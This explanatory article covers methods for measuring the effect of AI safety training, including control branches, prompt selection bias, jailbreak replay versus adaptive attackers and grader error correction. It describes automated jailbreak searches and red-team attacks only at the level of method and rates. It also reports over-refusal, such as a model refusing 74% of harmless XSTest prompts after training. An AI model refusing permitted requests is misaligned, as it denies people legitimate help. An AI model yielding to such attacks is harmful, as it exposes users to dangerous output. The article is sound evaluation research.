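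The finished Think model was also less safe than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The two branches share a base model, but Latif and colleagues warn that they differ in both data and objectives, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training. The test settings also differed. Instruct models could write at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and Think models 12,000, while the base model received its prompts in a different format from all the later stages.

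Five more versions of OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning towards other goals. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. A model's violation rate can therefore move by 15 to 30 points between checkpoints when safety is not the stated aim of the training. These versions also differ in their data, so the figures don't show what caused the changes.

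### Two branches from one checkpoint

The cleanest control comes from two copies of a checkpoint saved just before safety training begins. The developer trains both on the same ordinary data for the same number of steps, but adds safety data for one copy and an equal amount of neutral data for the other. Both then go through the same later training and the same tests. The difference between their violation rates directly estimates the second bracket of the formula, because their training is otherwise identical.

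General instruction data often contains refusals, so it needs checking. If the control learns to refuse from those examples, the experiment will understate the effect of safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports removing every reply that opened with a refusal, and all rows from a known safety dataset, from the general data before adding safety data to a model.

The control also needs the right amount of data, because changing the quantity can itself change the result. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), researchers removed examples that seemed to make models less safe and, in a separate control, removed examples at random. An automated attack on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on all the data and 52.0% after the random removal. A change of about four points can therefore occur even when the removed examples aren't chosen for their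 effect on safety.

Two branches can also differ because of random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) accounts for this by repeating the later training with three random seeds. Its branches split late in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and then go through identical fine-tuning and preference training. Because these later stages were identical, the researchers could trace the safety branch's slightly lower capability to the data in the last part of pretraining.

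A developer doesn't need a separate control if safety training is the only change between the two checkpoints. In a second experiment, Latif and colleagues trained the released VibeThinker-3B to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, using only 30 prompts. On 200 other harmful prompts, with eight answers to each, the unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy on 200 maths problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the drop. The result comes from a single training run, and the same model graded the answers in both training and the test.

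Even when safety training clearly reduces unsafe answers, it may also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, and its average rate of unsafe answers across a wider set of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. Because they compared the trained model with the same model they had started from, their training almost certainly caused the drop. But over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the 26-point drop could therefore have come from the model learning to refuse anything that looked sensitive.

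### Safety data in pretraining

Safety training can begin before a model is able to follow instructions. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch using the same recipe, some on ordinary web text and others on text altered for safety. The alterations included rewriting harmful passages to explain the danger, and adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses and texts that teach moral lessons. When the base models were given the beginning of a harmful text to continue, the ordinary model complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

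All the models then had the same instruction training, except for a small share of specially marked examples given to some of them. This training included safety examples, and afterwards the gap almost disappeared, with Maini and colleagues describing every model's rate as near zero. The gap reopened when they trained the models further on harmless school maths problems. The ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only slightly.

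Using the base model as the early model gives developers less credit for safety work done during pretraining. The safety-pretrained model starts from a lower rate, so it will show a smaller D than the ordinary one, even though it keeps its caution better.

The researchers also added the ingredients one at a time and measured how often attacks succeeded after the maths training.

| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeeded | Change from the row above |
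|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

The changes add up to the full drop of 18.8 points, but the size of each depends on the order in which they were added. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their own figures it brought the smallest of the three reductions. It was also added last, when there were fewer successful attacks left to prevent, and might have done more if it had been added first. Removing harmful text made the model worse in this experiment, as the rise in the second row shows, so a change that sounds like a safety measure may not improve safety.

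In *Safety Pretraining*, the shared safety examples hid the difference between the models until the maths training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving safety prompts out of the later fine-tuning. Its Qwen3 models had their safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning. Because they were then fine-tuned on general data alone, later safety training cannot explain why they still resisted attacks better than every baseline afterwards.

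Much of the *Safety Pretraining* team later worked on *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which again used models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all, and until then each model trained only on text rated safe. All the models later had the same instruction training, and a model built for HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, graded their responses.

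The method of generating answers can change which model looks safest. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started getting the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the least safe was the one that never got it. After further training on maths, starting the safety data at about 20% worked best. Starting it at the beginning of pretraining was best when answers were generated with a method that steers the model away from text it associates with a danger label.

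Models that start safety training earlier also see more safety data, so these models differ in both timing and amount. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. This rules out the simplest alternative, that only the amount matters, but it doesn't show how much of each difference is due to timing. Measuring that would require models that all see the same amount of safety data at different points in training.

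### OpenAI's safe-completions experiments

Most of these experiments use small open models. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare controlled experiment on a model closer to a commercial product, along with a comparison of two actual products. The paper examines whether a new kind of safety training works better than teaching a model when to refuse.

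Refusal training makes a model's response depend heavily on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3 refused to give electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the wording seemed suspicious, but gave them in full when the same question was worded like an engineering problem. Safe-completion training is based on the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product. Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the explanation.

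For the controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models in a set-up like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The models had the same architecture, pretraining data, general post-training and amount of safety training, but one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The researchers also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in architecture, data and overall ability as well.

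Both pairs of models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT use, four times each. Reasoning models graded the answers and sorted the prompts into harmless, malicious and "dual-use", where the same information could serve either purpose. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people also compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which.

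| | Controlled pair | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Intended differences | Kind of safety training | Kind of safety training, architecture, data, ability |
| Safety, automatic grading | Better on dual-use prompts, similar on the rest | 9 points higher on dual-use prompts, 10 on malicious ones |
| Answers that people rated safe | 87%, then 90% | 85%, then 90% |
| Average human safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51, then 2.57 | 2.46, then 2.59 |
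| Answers that people rated clearly unsafe | 33% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Judged more helpful by people | New training 53%, old 30% | GPT-5 Thinking 56%, o3 32% |
| Safety on 620 biology prompts | About the same | Substantially better |

The controlled pair supports the causal claim that replacing refusal training with safe-completion training made this kind of model considerably more helpful, and somewhat safer when a request was ambiguous. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably less severe. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit behaviour to allow more general information, so it helps that the human reviewers did not see the policy.

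The product comparison adds evidence that the new training is compatible with a large safety improvement in a model people use. It also rules out the worry that the method works only in a small experiment and fails badly in a full-scale product. But it cannot show how much of the larger improvement came from the training method. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe completion suits stronger models especially well. This is plausible, but GPT-5 Thinking's other advantages could produce the same pattern.

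The average human rating rose by 0.06 in the controlled pair and 0.13 between the products. These figures don't establish that safe-completion training accounts for just under half of the products' improvement, because the controlled pair were built like o4-mini and the same change could have had a larger or smaller effect on GPT-5. To measure that effect, OpenAI would need to train a second GPT-5 Thinking with refusal training and everything else unchanged.

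The biology prompts show most clearly why this matters. The controlled pair were about equally safe, though the new training raised helpfulness by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3 on the same prompts, and the grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled experiment gives little support for the idea that safe-completion training made the model safer on biology, though a reader with only the product figures would probably conclude that it did.

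Neither pair shows the total effect of safety training, because all four models had some. The controlled experiment measures what OpenAI gained by replacing one kind of safety training with another. An early-versus-released comparison is usually presented as showing what safety training achieved compared with none, and measuring that would require a third branch with no safety training.

### Phi-3 and repeated rounds of training

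A control branch is easiest to make when safety training happens once, at a known point. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft instead put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of a "break-fix" cycle. In each round, one team prepared safety data, trained several candidate models, tested them and passed the most promising to an independent red team. The weaknesses the red team found guided the next round of data.

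Microsoft tested the models on the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of training and found 75% less harmful content on average afterwards. It cautions that the percentages of harmful content in its chart are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. The red team's findings also guided the training, so the prompts may favour the finished models.

It is harder to tell what the "before" models are. Microsoft describes the comparison as before and after several rounds, and also as with and without safety alignment. These descriptions are equivalent only if the "before" models had no safety training. Each intermediate model is the result of one round and the starting point of the next. Suppose the violation rate is 40% before the first round and 24%, 14% and 10% after the first, second and third rounds. The reduction is 75% measured from the start,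 58% from the end of the first round, and 29% from the end of the second.

Microsoft also mixed the safety data with general training data, so each round could change ability and instruction following as well as caution. A control would have to go through every round with the general data alone. The developer would also have to decide whether to give the control the same general data, since the team may have chosen some of it in response to earlier safety results. Keeping the model from the end of each round and reporting every model's violation rate on the same prompts would require no extra training, and would at least keep the main reported result from depending on which model is chosen as "before".

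### What outsiders can do without the checkpoints

Outsiders can't build the missing control for a closed model, but they can measure some of the other differences. If the product lets users change the reasoning setting, outsiders can run the same prompts at each setting, as Latif and colleagues did with Qwen3. They can also record answer lengths, include harmless prompts, and count missing answers separately from refusals. If two products differ in safety but also differ greatly on these measures, the case for crediting safety training is weaker.

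Filters limit how well comparing checkpoints can isolate the effect of safety training. When Latif and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through its API, 115 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests returned an empty reply and OpenAI blocked another 96. Counting all 211 as safe gives an unsafe rate of 2.5%, and excluding them gives 3.0%. The difference is small, but for more than a sixth of the requests, the results don't show what the model itself would have written. The researchers also couldn't see the model's reasoning and had no record of the exact version they tested.

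Researchers can run controlled experiments on open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* added the same safety data to several starting checkpoints, including OLMo 3 models from different stages, to test whether the data's effect depended on the starting point. Outsiders could use the same approach to check whether a method a company describes works on a model with published checkpoints. If it did, the company's account would be more believable, but the size of the effect in the company's own model would still be unknown.

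Outsiders have to rely on the developer for a controlled comparison, but the developer needn't release any parameters. OpenAI published results for its controlled pair without making either model public. When a system card credits safety training with an improvement, readers can reasonably ask the developer for a control branch's violation rate on the same prompts and a list of what else differed.

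## Choosing the prompts

The prompts a developer chooses can create a large D between two models that are equally safe, or even between two runs of the same model. A control branch doesn't help with this, because the developer tests it on the same prompts.

### Prompts that the early model failed

Developers tend to save the prompts that drew harmful answers. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 risky prompts and gives each to the early model once. The model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to half of the prompts and a 35% chance for the other half, though the developer doesn't know which are which. On average, the first half produces 25 harmful answers and the second half 175. The developer saves these 200 prompts as a test set. The early model's violation rate on that set is 100% by construction.

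Now suppose the developer runs the same model on the 200 prompts again, with no training in between. The expected number of failures is

25 × 0.05 + 175 × 0.35 = 62.5

which is about 31% of 200. The violation rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 31%, although the model hasn't changed at all. On the full 1,000 prompts it would have been about 20% both times.

The fall happens because each failure was partly bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the second run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is a common problem in medical research. According to *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, pain trials often recruit people whose pain is unusually bad that day, so their average rating improves later even without treatment. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this is easily mistaken for a programme's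 effect when there is no comparison group. A developer can check for it more easily than a doctor can, because the developer can run the early version of the model again.

The seven pairs in GPT-4's system card, all of them known failures of GPT-4-early, have this problem.

Luck plays a larger role when a model refuses less consistently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested consistency in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters by repeating prompts with different random seeds and at different temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of words is). A single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time overall, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. A list of failures from one run will therefore include some prompts that the model usually refuses.

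Keeping only the prompts that fail twice in a row doesn't solve the problem. In the example, about 62 prompts would fail both times, and the unchanged model would fail about 34% of those on a third run. No filter could do much better, because the model never had more than a 35% chance of failing any prompt.

The remedy is to discard the answers used to choose the prompts and collect new answers from both models. Suppose safety training halves the chance of failure on every prompt.

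| | Early model, first run | Early model, fresh run | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| The 200 prompts that failed | 100% | 31% | 16% |

The developer would report a fall of 84 points on the saved prompts if it used the first run. With fresh answers, the fall is about 16 points, which correctly shows that the rate halved. This is still larger than the 10-point fall on the full set because the saved prompts are harder on average.

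### When fresh answers are not enough

Collecting fresh answers to the prompts the early model failed removes the effect of luck, but those prompts still overrepresent the early model's weaknesses. Suppose the early model fails 35% of drug prompts and 5% of fraud prompts, and these rates are reversed for the released model. With 500 prompts of each kind, both models have a violation rate of 20%. But the early model's failures will consist of about 175 drug prompts and 25 fraud prompts. On fresh runs of those 200 prompts, the early model fails 31% and the released model about 9%. The developer would report a 22-point improvement even though the weakness had only moved from drugs to fraud.

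*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a similar bias in ordinary language tests made harder by selecting questions that a particular model gets wrong. Such tests can be unduly hard for that model, and the ranking of models changed as the researchers used stronger models to select the questions. The selection also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. In a safety test, those would be requests where it is debatable whether an answer breaks policy.

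The simplest way to avoid this is to choose the prompts before either model answers them. If the developer wants a set of known failures, it can collect the failures of both models and then run both again on the combined set. In the drugs and fraud example, that gives equal numbers of drug and fraud prompts, and both models fail 20% of them. The developer can also select prompts based on a third model's answers. For a gender bias test reported in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, then used them to compare three newer models. These prompts are much harder than those in normal use, but they weren't selected based on the answers of any of the three models being compared.

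OpenAI's main test of disallowed content, the Production Benchmarks, is harder to judge. In the same card, OpenAI explains that it based these tests on requests that its models at the time still handled imperfectly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The selection also affects comparisons between models. An older model whose failures helped shape the test starts at a disadvantage against a newer one, even if OpenAI collects fresh answers from both.

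The disadvantage is evidently too small to guarantee that the newer model scores better. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update to ChatGPT, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced on two of eight categories of disallowed content (gore and sexual content). There was no significant difference on the other six.

The same card allows a rough check on the size of the selection effect. OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts. One set was conversations that users had flagged because an earlier model got something wrong, and another was conversations typical of fact-heavy use. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Selection therefore probably contributed little, because otherwise the improvement should have been larger on the flagged conversations. Developers could do the same check for safety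 by reporting results on known failures next to results on prompts chosen some other way.

Selection can also happen after the results are in. In the running example, the released model fails 12 of 400 harmful requests. Suppose a reviewer checks those 12 and removes six as ambiguous, four of which the early model also failed. The released model's failure rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, while the early model's stays at about 35%. Even if the reviewer is right about all six, the comparison unfairly favors the released model if nobody has looked for ambiguous requests among the other 388, which include most of the early model's failures. A reviewer who doesn't know how either model answered can check all 400 fairly.

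### Attacks written against an earlier version

Attacks need more care than ordinary requests, because people develop them by trial and error against a particular model. For example, according to OpenAI's September 2024 card for o1-preview and o1-mini, human testers wrote jailbreaks mainly against earlier versions of these models. OpenAI then reran the jailbreaks on o1-preview and GPT-4o, and found that o1-preview did better than both GPT-4o and its own earlier versions in most categories.

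The comparison with the earlier versions is biased in o1-preview's favour. Testers try many wordings and keep the ones that work, so the attacks fit the weaknesses of the version being tested. Almost any later change to the model, even one unrelated to safety, could stop some of these attacks from working. And if OpenAI also used the jailbreaks in training, the released model would have been tested on prompts from its own training data.

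The comparison with GPT-4o is stronger evidence. The testers developed the attacks against early versions of o1-preview, not GPT-4o, so the test should, if anything, have been harder for o1-preview. Its better results therefore count in its favour, unless they came from training on those attacks.

The same card also gives results for attacks aimed at the models under test. Outside partners took requests a model had refused and used automated methods to search for ways to get an answer. OpenAI reports that o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time, even though it had improved on the replayed ones, and o1-mini resisted them 15% of the time. These results are a better guide than the replayed attacks to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they don't measure the effect of safety training, which would require running the same search against an earlier version.

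To measure both things, a developer can have testers spend the same amount of time writing 100 attacks against each model. The developer keeps every attack, including the ones that didn't work, and runs all 200 on both models, collecting new answers for each. The results might look like this.

| | Success against the early model | Success against the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written against the early model | 60% | 10% |
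| Attacks written against the released model | 35% | 45% |

Replaying the old attacks gives a drop of 50 points, from 60% to 10%. But when each model faces the attacks written for it, the drop is only 15 points, from 60% to 45%. The first result shows that the released model resists most of the old attacks. The second is closer to what will happen after release, when attackers will target the released model.

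Replayed attacks are useful for checking that old weaknesses haven't come back. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, that it reruns the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and is also carrying out a new round with its latest automated attackers. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much of that gap reflects better safety training depends partly on which model the attacks were meant to defeat.

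OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that other AI models wrote the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which reduces the risk that Astra did well only because it had trained on similar attacks. The comparison is still uneven, though, because the attacks were aimed at the older models.

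OpenAI also tested Astra and earlier models with attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach according to the replies. Astra did better here too. This is stronger evidence than the results from the fixed set, because the attacks adapted to each model.

The number of attempts matters a great deal with attackers like these. OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Suppose the attempts are independent, and each has a 5% chance of defeating the early model and a 2% chance of defeating the released one.

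| Attempts allowed | Early model resists all | Released model resists all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 29 points |

The models are the same in every row, so a report has to give the number of attempts, which must be the same for both models.

A milder version of the replay problem affects any test that uses saved conversations. If the earlier replies came from another model, the model under test has to continue an exchange it might have handled differently. OpenAI partly addresses this in the GPT-5.4 card with tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. These tests are more realistic, but the two models no longer receive exactly the same prompts. The developer can still keep the simulated user's instructions and the length of the conversation the same for both.

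### A changed mix of easy and hard prompts

Even with fair prompts, the violation rate depends on how many of them are hard. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its violation rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

If nine in ten prompts are easy, it is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

The rate has fallen by 15 points, or nearly three-quarters, with no change in the model.

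Changing the mix of prompts can even hide a decline. Suppose the released model fails 3% of easy prompts and 45% of hard ones, both higher rates than the early model's. If the developer tested the early model on the even mix and the released model on the mostly easy one, the measured failure rate would still drop from 21% to 7.2%. On the even mix, the released model would have failed 24% of prompts.

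This can happen by accident. A team might add a batch of simple prompts between the two tests, translate some into new languages, or lose some of the hardest ones because a filter blocked them. The most reliable protection is to use exactly the same prompts for both models. If that isn't possible, the developer can report the rate for each group of prompts and then combine the rates using the same weights for both models, as in the 24% above.

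Real results can differ between easy and hard prompts as much as they do in the example. In the September 2024 card, OpenAI tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on two sets of disallowed requests. On the standard set, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 1% of the time and o1-preview 0.5%. On the challenging set, the rates were 28.7% and 6.6%. The difference between the models is therefore half a percentage point on the standard set and about 22 points on the challenging one. Neither is the "true" difference, so a developer who quotes only the second should say that the prompts were chosen to be hard.

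Hard prompts are useful because harmful answers are rare in ordinary use. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI describes a trial that used typical conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each and graded the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,100 replies. A test with 400 prompts like these would probably find no violations, so it would be nearly useless for comparing two versions. The trial is better suited to estimating how often users will encounter a problem, and OpenAI used it mainly to look for large increases.

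### When developers replace a prompt set

Prompt sets become saturated as models improve, meaning that nearly every model gets a perfect score and the set can't show further progress. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that its standard set had become relatively saturated and no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. It planned to stop publishing that set and instead use the Production Benchmarks, which are harder and involve longer conversations. It told readers to expect lower scores on the new set.

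OpenAI handled the change well in one respect. The GPT-5 card gives results for both sets, including for older models, so readers can see how the same models did on each. On the harder set, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, though OpenAI judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity.

Anthropic, by contrast, says in its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it dropped a set of harder prompts it had introduced as recently as Claude Opus 4.6. Recent models had quickly scored at or near the maximum on the set, and it added little to the original, smaller one. Anthropic had produced the harder prompts by automatically transforming others, and it now prefers to have its policy experts keep revising the standard prompts. This suggests that prompts meant to be difficult aren't always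 difficult in practice, and that developers should check how hard a set is by running models on it.

| Card | Change to the prompts | What the developer says about comparing scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Standard set on its way out, Production Benchmarks in | Expect lower scores on the new set |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Older jailbreak set replaced by conversations with an adapting attacker | Older models' scores may differ slightly from those at launch |
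| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Harder set dropped, standard set revised | Earlier models' scores differ from those in past cards |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Production Benchmarks kept, though datasets change over time | Scores found only in earlier cards are generally not comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same | The same |

In the last two warnings, which are the clearest, OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should compare only scores that appear in the same table. The name "Production Benchmarks" on two cards therefore doesn't mean that the two models answered the same prompts.

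To compare an early model with the released one, the developer must therefore keep the early checkpoint in working order, not just its old score. If the prompts change between March and June, the developer has to run the March checkpoint on the June prompts. Running both models on both sets is better, because it shows whether the improvement depends on the set. The same applies when a single set is constantly revised. If Anthropic's experts add a prompt because a current model handles it badly, that reintroduces a little of the selection effect, so it helps to record when each prompt was added and why.

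### Harmless prompts

A model can lower its violation rate just by refusing more of everything. Take the invented early model, which gives harmful answers to 35% of harmful requests and refuses 8% of harmless ones. Suppose a crude change makes it refuse, at random, 60% of the requests it would otherwise have answered. Its violation rate falls to 14%, a gain of 21 points. But it now refuses 63% of harmless requests:

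8% + 0.6 × 92% = 63.2%

The "safer" model is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple measure is the share of harmful requests it handles safely minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. This fell from 65 − 8 = 57 points before the change to 86 − 63 = 23 points afterwards.

Random refusals would show up on almost any harmless prompts. The model is more likely to learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, which the developer will see only if the harmless prompts also sound dangerous. The table compares two possible released models, one that has learned to tell dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous, and one that refuses whole topics.

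| | Early model | Released model, careful | Released model, refuses topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Refusals of everyday requests, such as recipes | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Refusals of matched harmless requests | 8% | 13% | 62% |

Unlike the first two rows, the third separates the released models, because it matches each harmless request to a harmful one in subject, wording, length and language. For example, a request to explain how a poison harms the body could be paired with one for help poisoning someone. OpenAI uses prompts of this kind, such as a request to translate into Spanish a question about building a bomb. XSTest, the public set that *Safety for Whom?* used to measure over-refusal, also includes a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

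OpenAI found that o1-preview complied with 93% of the harmless prompts in the standard set and 97.6% of those in XSTest, compared with 91% and 92.4% for GPT-4o. General over-caution is therefore unlikely to explain o1-preview's much better result on the challenging set. The evidence would be stronger if the harmless prompts were matched to the challenging requests, since o1-preview differed most from GPT-4o on those requests.

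In the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic matches harmful and harmless requests by category, reporting results for both across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. It also gives results with and without the system prompt from its claude.ai website, so readers can see whether a more cautious model also refuses more harmless requests.

| | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
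|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.02% | 0.83% | 0.36% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.57% | 2.22% | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.82% | 1.32% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

For Opus 4.8, the system prompt lowers harmful answers by 1.19 points and raises refusals of harmless requests by 0.13 points. For Sonnet 4.6, it lowers harmful answers and raises these refusals by about half a point each. That could be a poor tradeoff in practice, because harmless requests are far more common. If users send 100 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, Sonnet's system prompt causes about 100 extra refusals for each harmful answer it prevents.

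Very low refusal rates need the same caution as very low violation rates. Every model in the table refuses fewer than 1% of the harmless requests, which could mean that over-refusal is nearly solved or that the requests are too easy. Matching harmless and harmful requests by policy area doesn't settle this, since a harmless question about drugs may be nothing like the harmful ones. Writing the requests in pairs gives a harder test. In the Astra card, OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. A model that improves on both has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If it improves on one and gets worse on the other, it may only have become more or less willing to refuse.

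## Keeping the grader the same

The grader is the person or automated system that decides which answers break the policy. Changing the grader between the "before" and "after" runs can produce a large D on its own. Even a grader that stays the same can be stricter with one model than with the other.

### Kinds of grader

Human raters check each answer against a written policy. They can spot a dangerous detail in a polite reply, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about borderline cases.

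A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's Moderation API gives other companies access to several classifiers for filtering content. Classifiers take little compute to run on large numbers of answers, but a developer usually has to retrain them when the policy changes.

A language model can also act as the grader. It reads the request, the answer and a written rubric, then picks a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing the rubric, which is convenient but also makes accidental changes easy.

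The simplest graders search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any match as a refusal. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared this method with language models and people. They tested ten models, including several from *Safety Pretraining*, and a copy of each edited to weaken its refusals. Two people labelled the 20 systems' answers to ten prompts as refusals or not, and agreed on 195 of 200. ChatGPT-5's labels correlated with the human labels at about 0.98, compared with 0.75 for the phrase search. The phrase search counted too many refusals because helpful answers often contain stock disclaimers. Smaller language models tended to miss refusals that were indirect or came with some help. Ten prompts is a small sample, though, and recognising a refusal is easier than judging whether an answer is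 dangerous.

### How grader errors change the violation rate

Every grader misses some violations and wrongly flags some safe answers. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

Suppose a model's true violation rate is 10%. Grader A catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, so it reports

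0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

Grader B catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%, so it reports

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 7.9%

A developer who used grader A for the early model and grader B for the released one would report a fall of about 41% even if the two models were identical.

If the developer knows a grader's error rates, it can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

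For grader A this gives (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), and for grader B (7.9 − 1) ÷ (70 − 1), both of which equal 10%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders.

The error rates have to come from a calibration set, a collection of answers labelled by both people and the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the share of violations caught from the answers that people marked as violations, and the share of safe answers wrongly flagged from those they marked as safe. The set therefore needs plenty of both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from outside safety, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it caught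 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. If a safety grader with those error rates flagged 10% of answers, the estimated true violation rate would be about 8%.

The correction fails when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems that suggest titles missing from a catalogue, had only three labelled examples of missing titles for its film data, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Safety testers can also easily have too few labelled violations, because a random sample of 200 answers from a model with a 3% violation rate will contain only about six. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable with a weak grader, because the number it divides by is then close to zero.

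If a grader has the same error rates on both models, it can't create a difference where none exists. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed D = (share caught − share wrongly flagged) × true D

Grader A therefore shrinks every D to 85% of its true size. If the true rates are 35% and 3%, grader A gives 34.8% and 7.6%, for a D of about 27 points instead of 32. The released model's own rate is proportionally much further off, at more than double its true value, because nearly two-thirds of the answers flagged for that model are safe. That share grows as a model becomes safer.

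### When one grader favours one model

Using the same error rates for both models means assuming that the grader makes the same mistakes on each. This is risky because early and released models write differently. An early model may answer a harmful request directly, while a released one may apologise, warn of the danger and then give part of the answer. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in writing style raised by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that graders missed.

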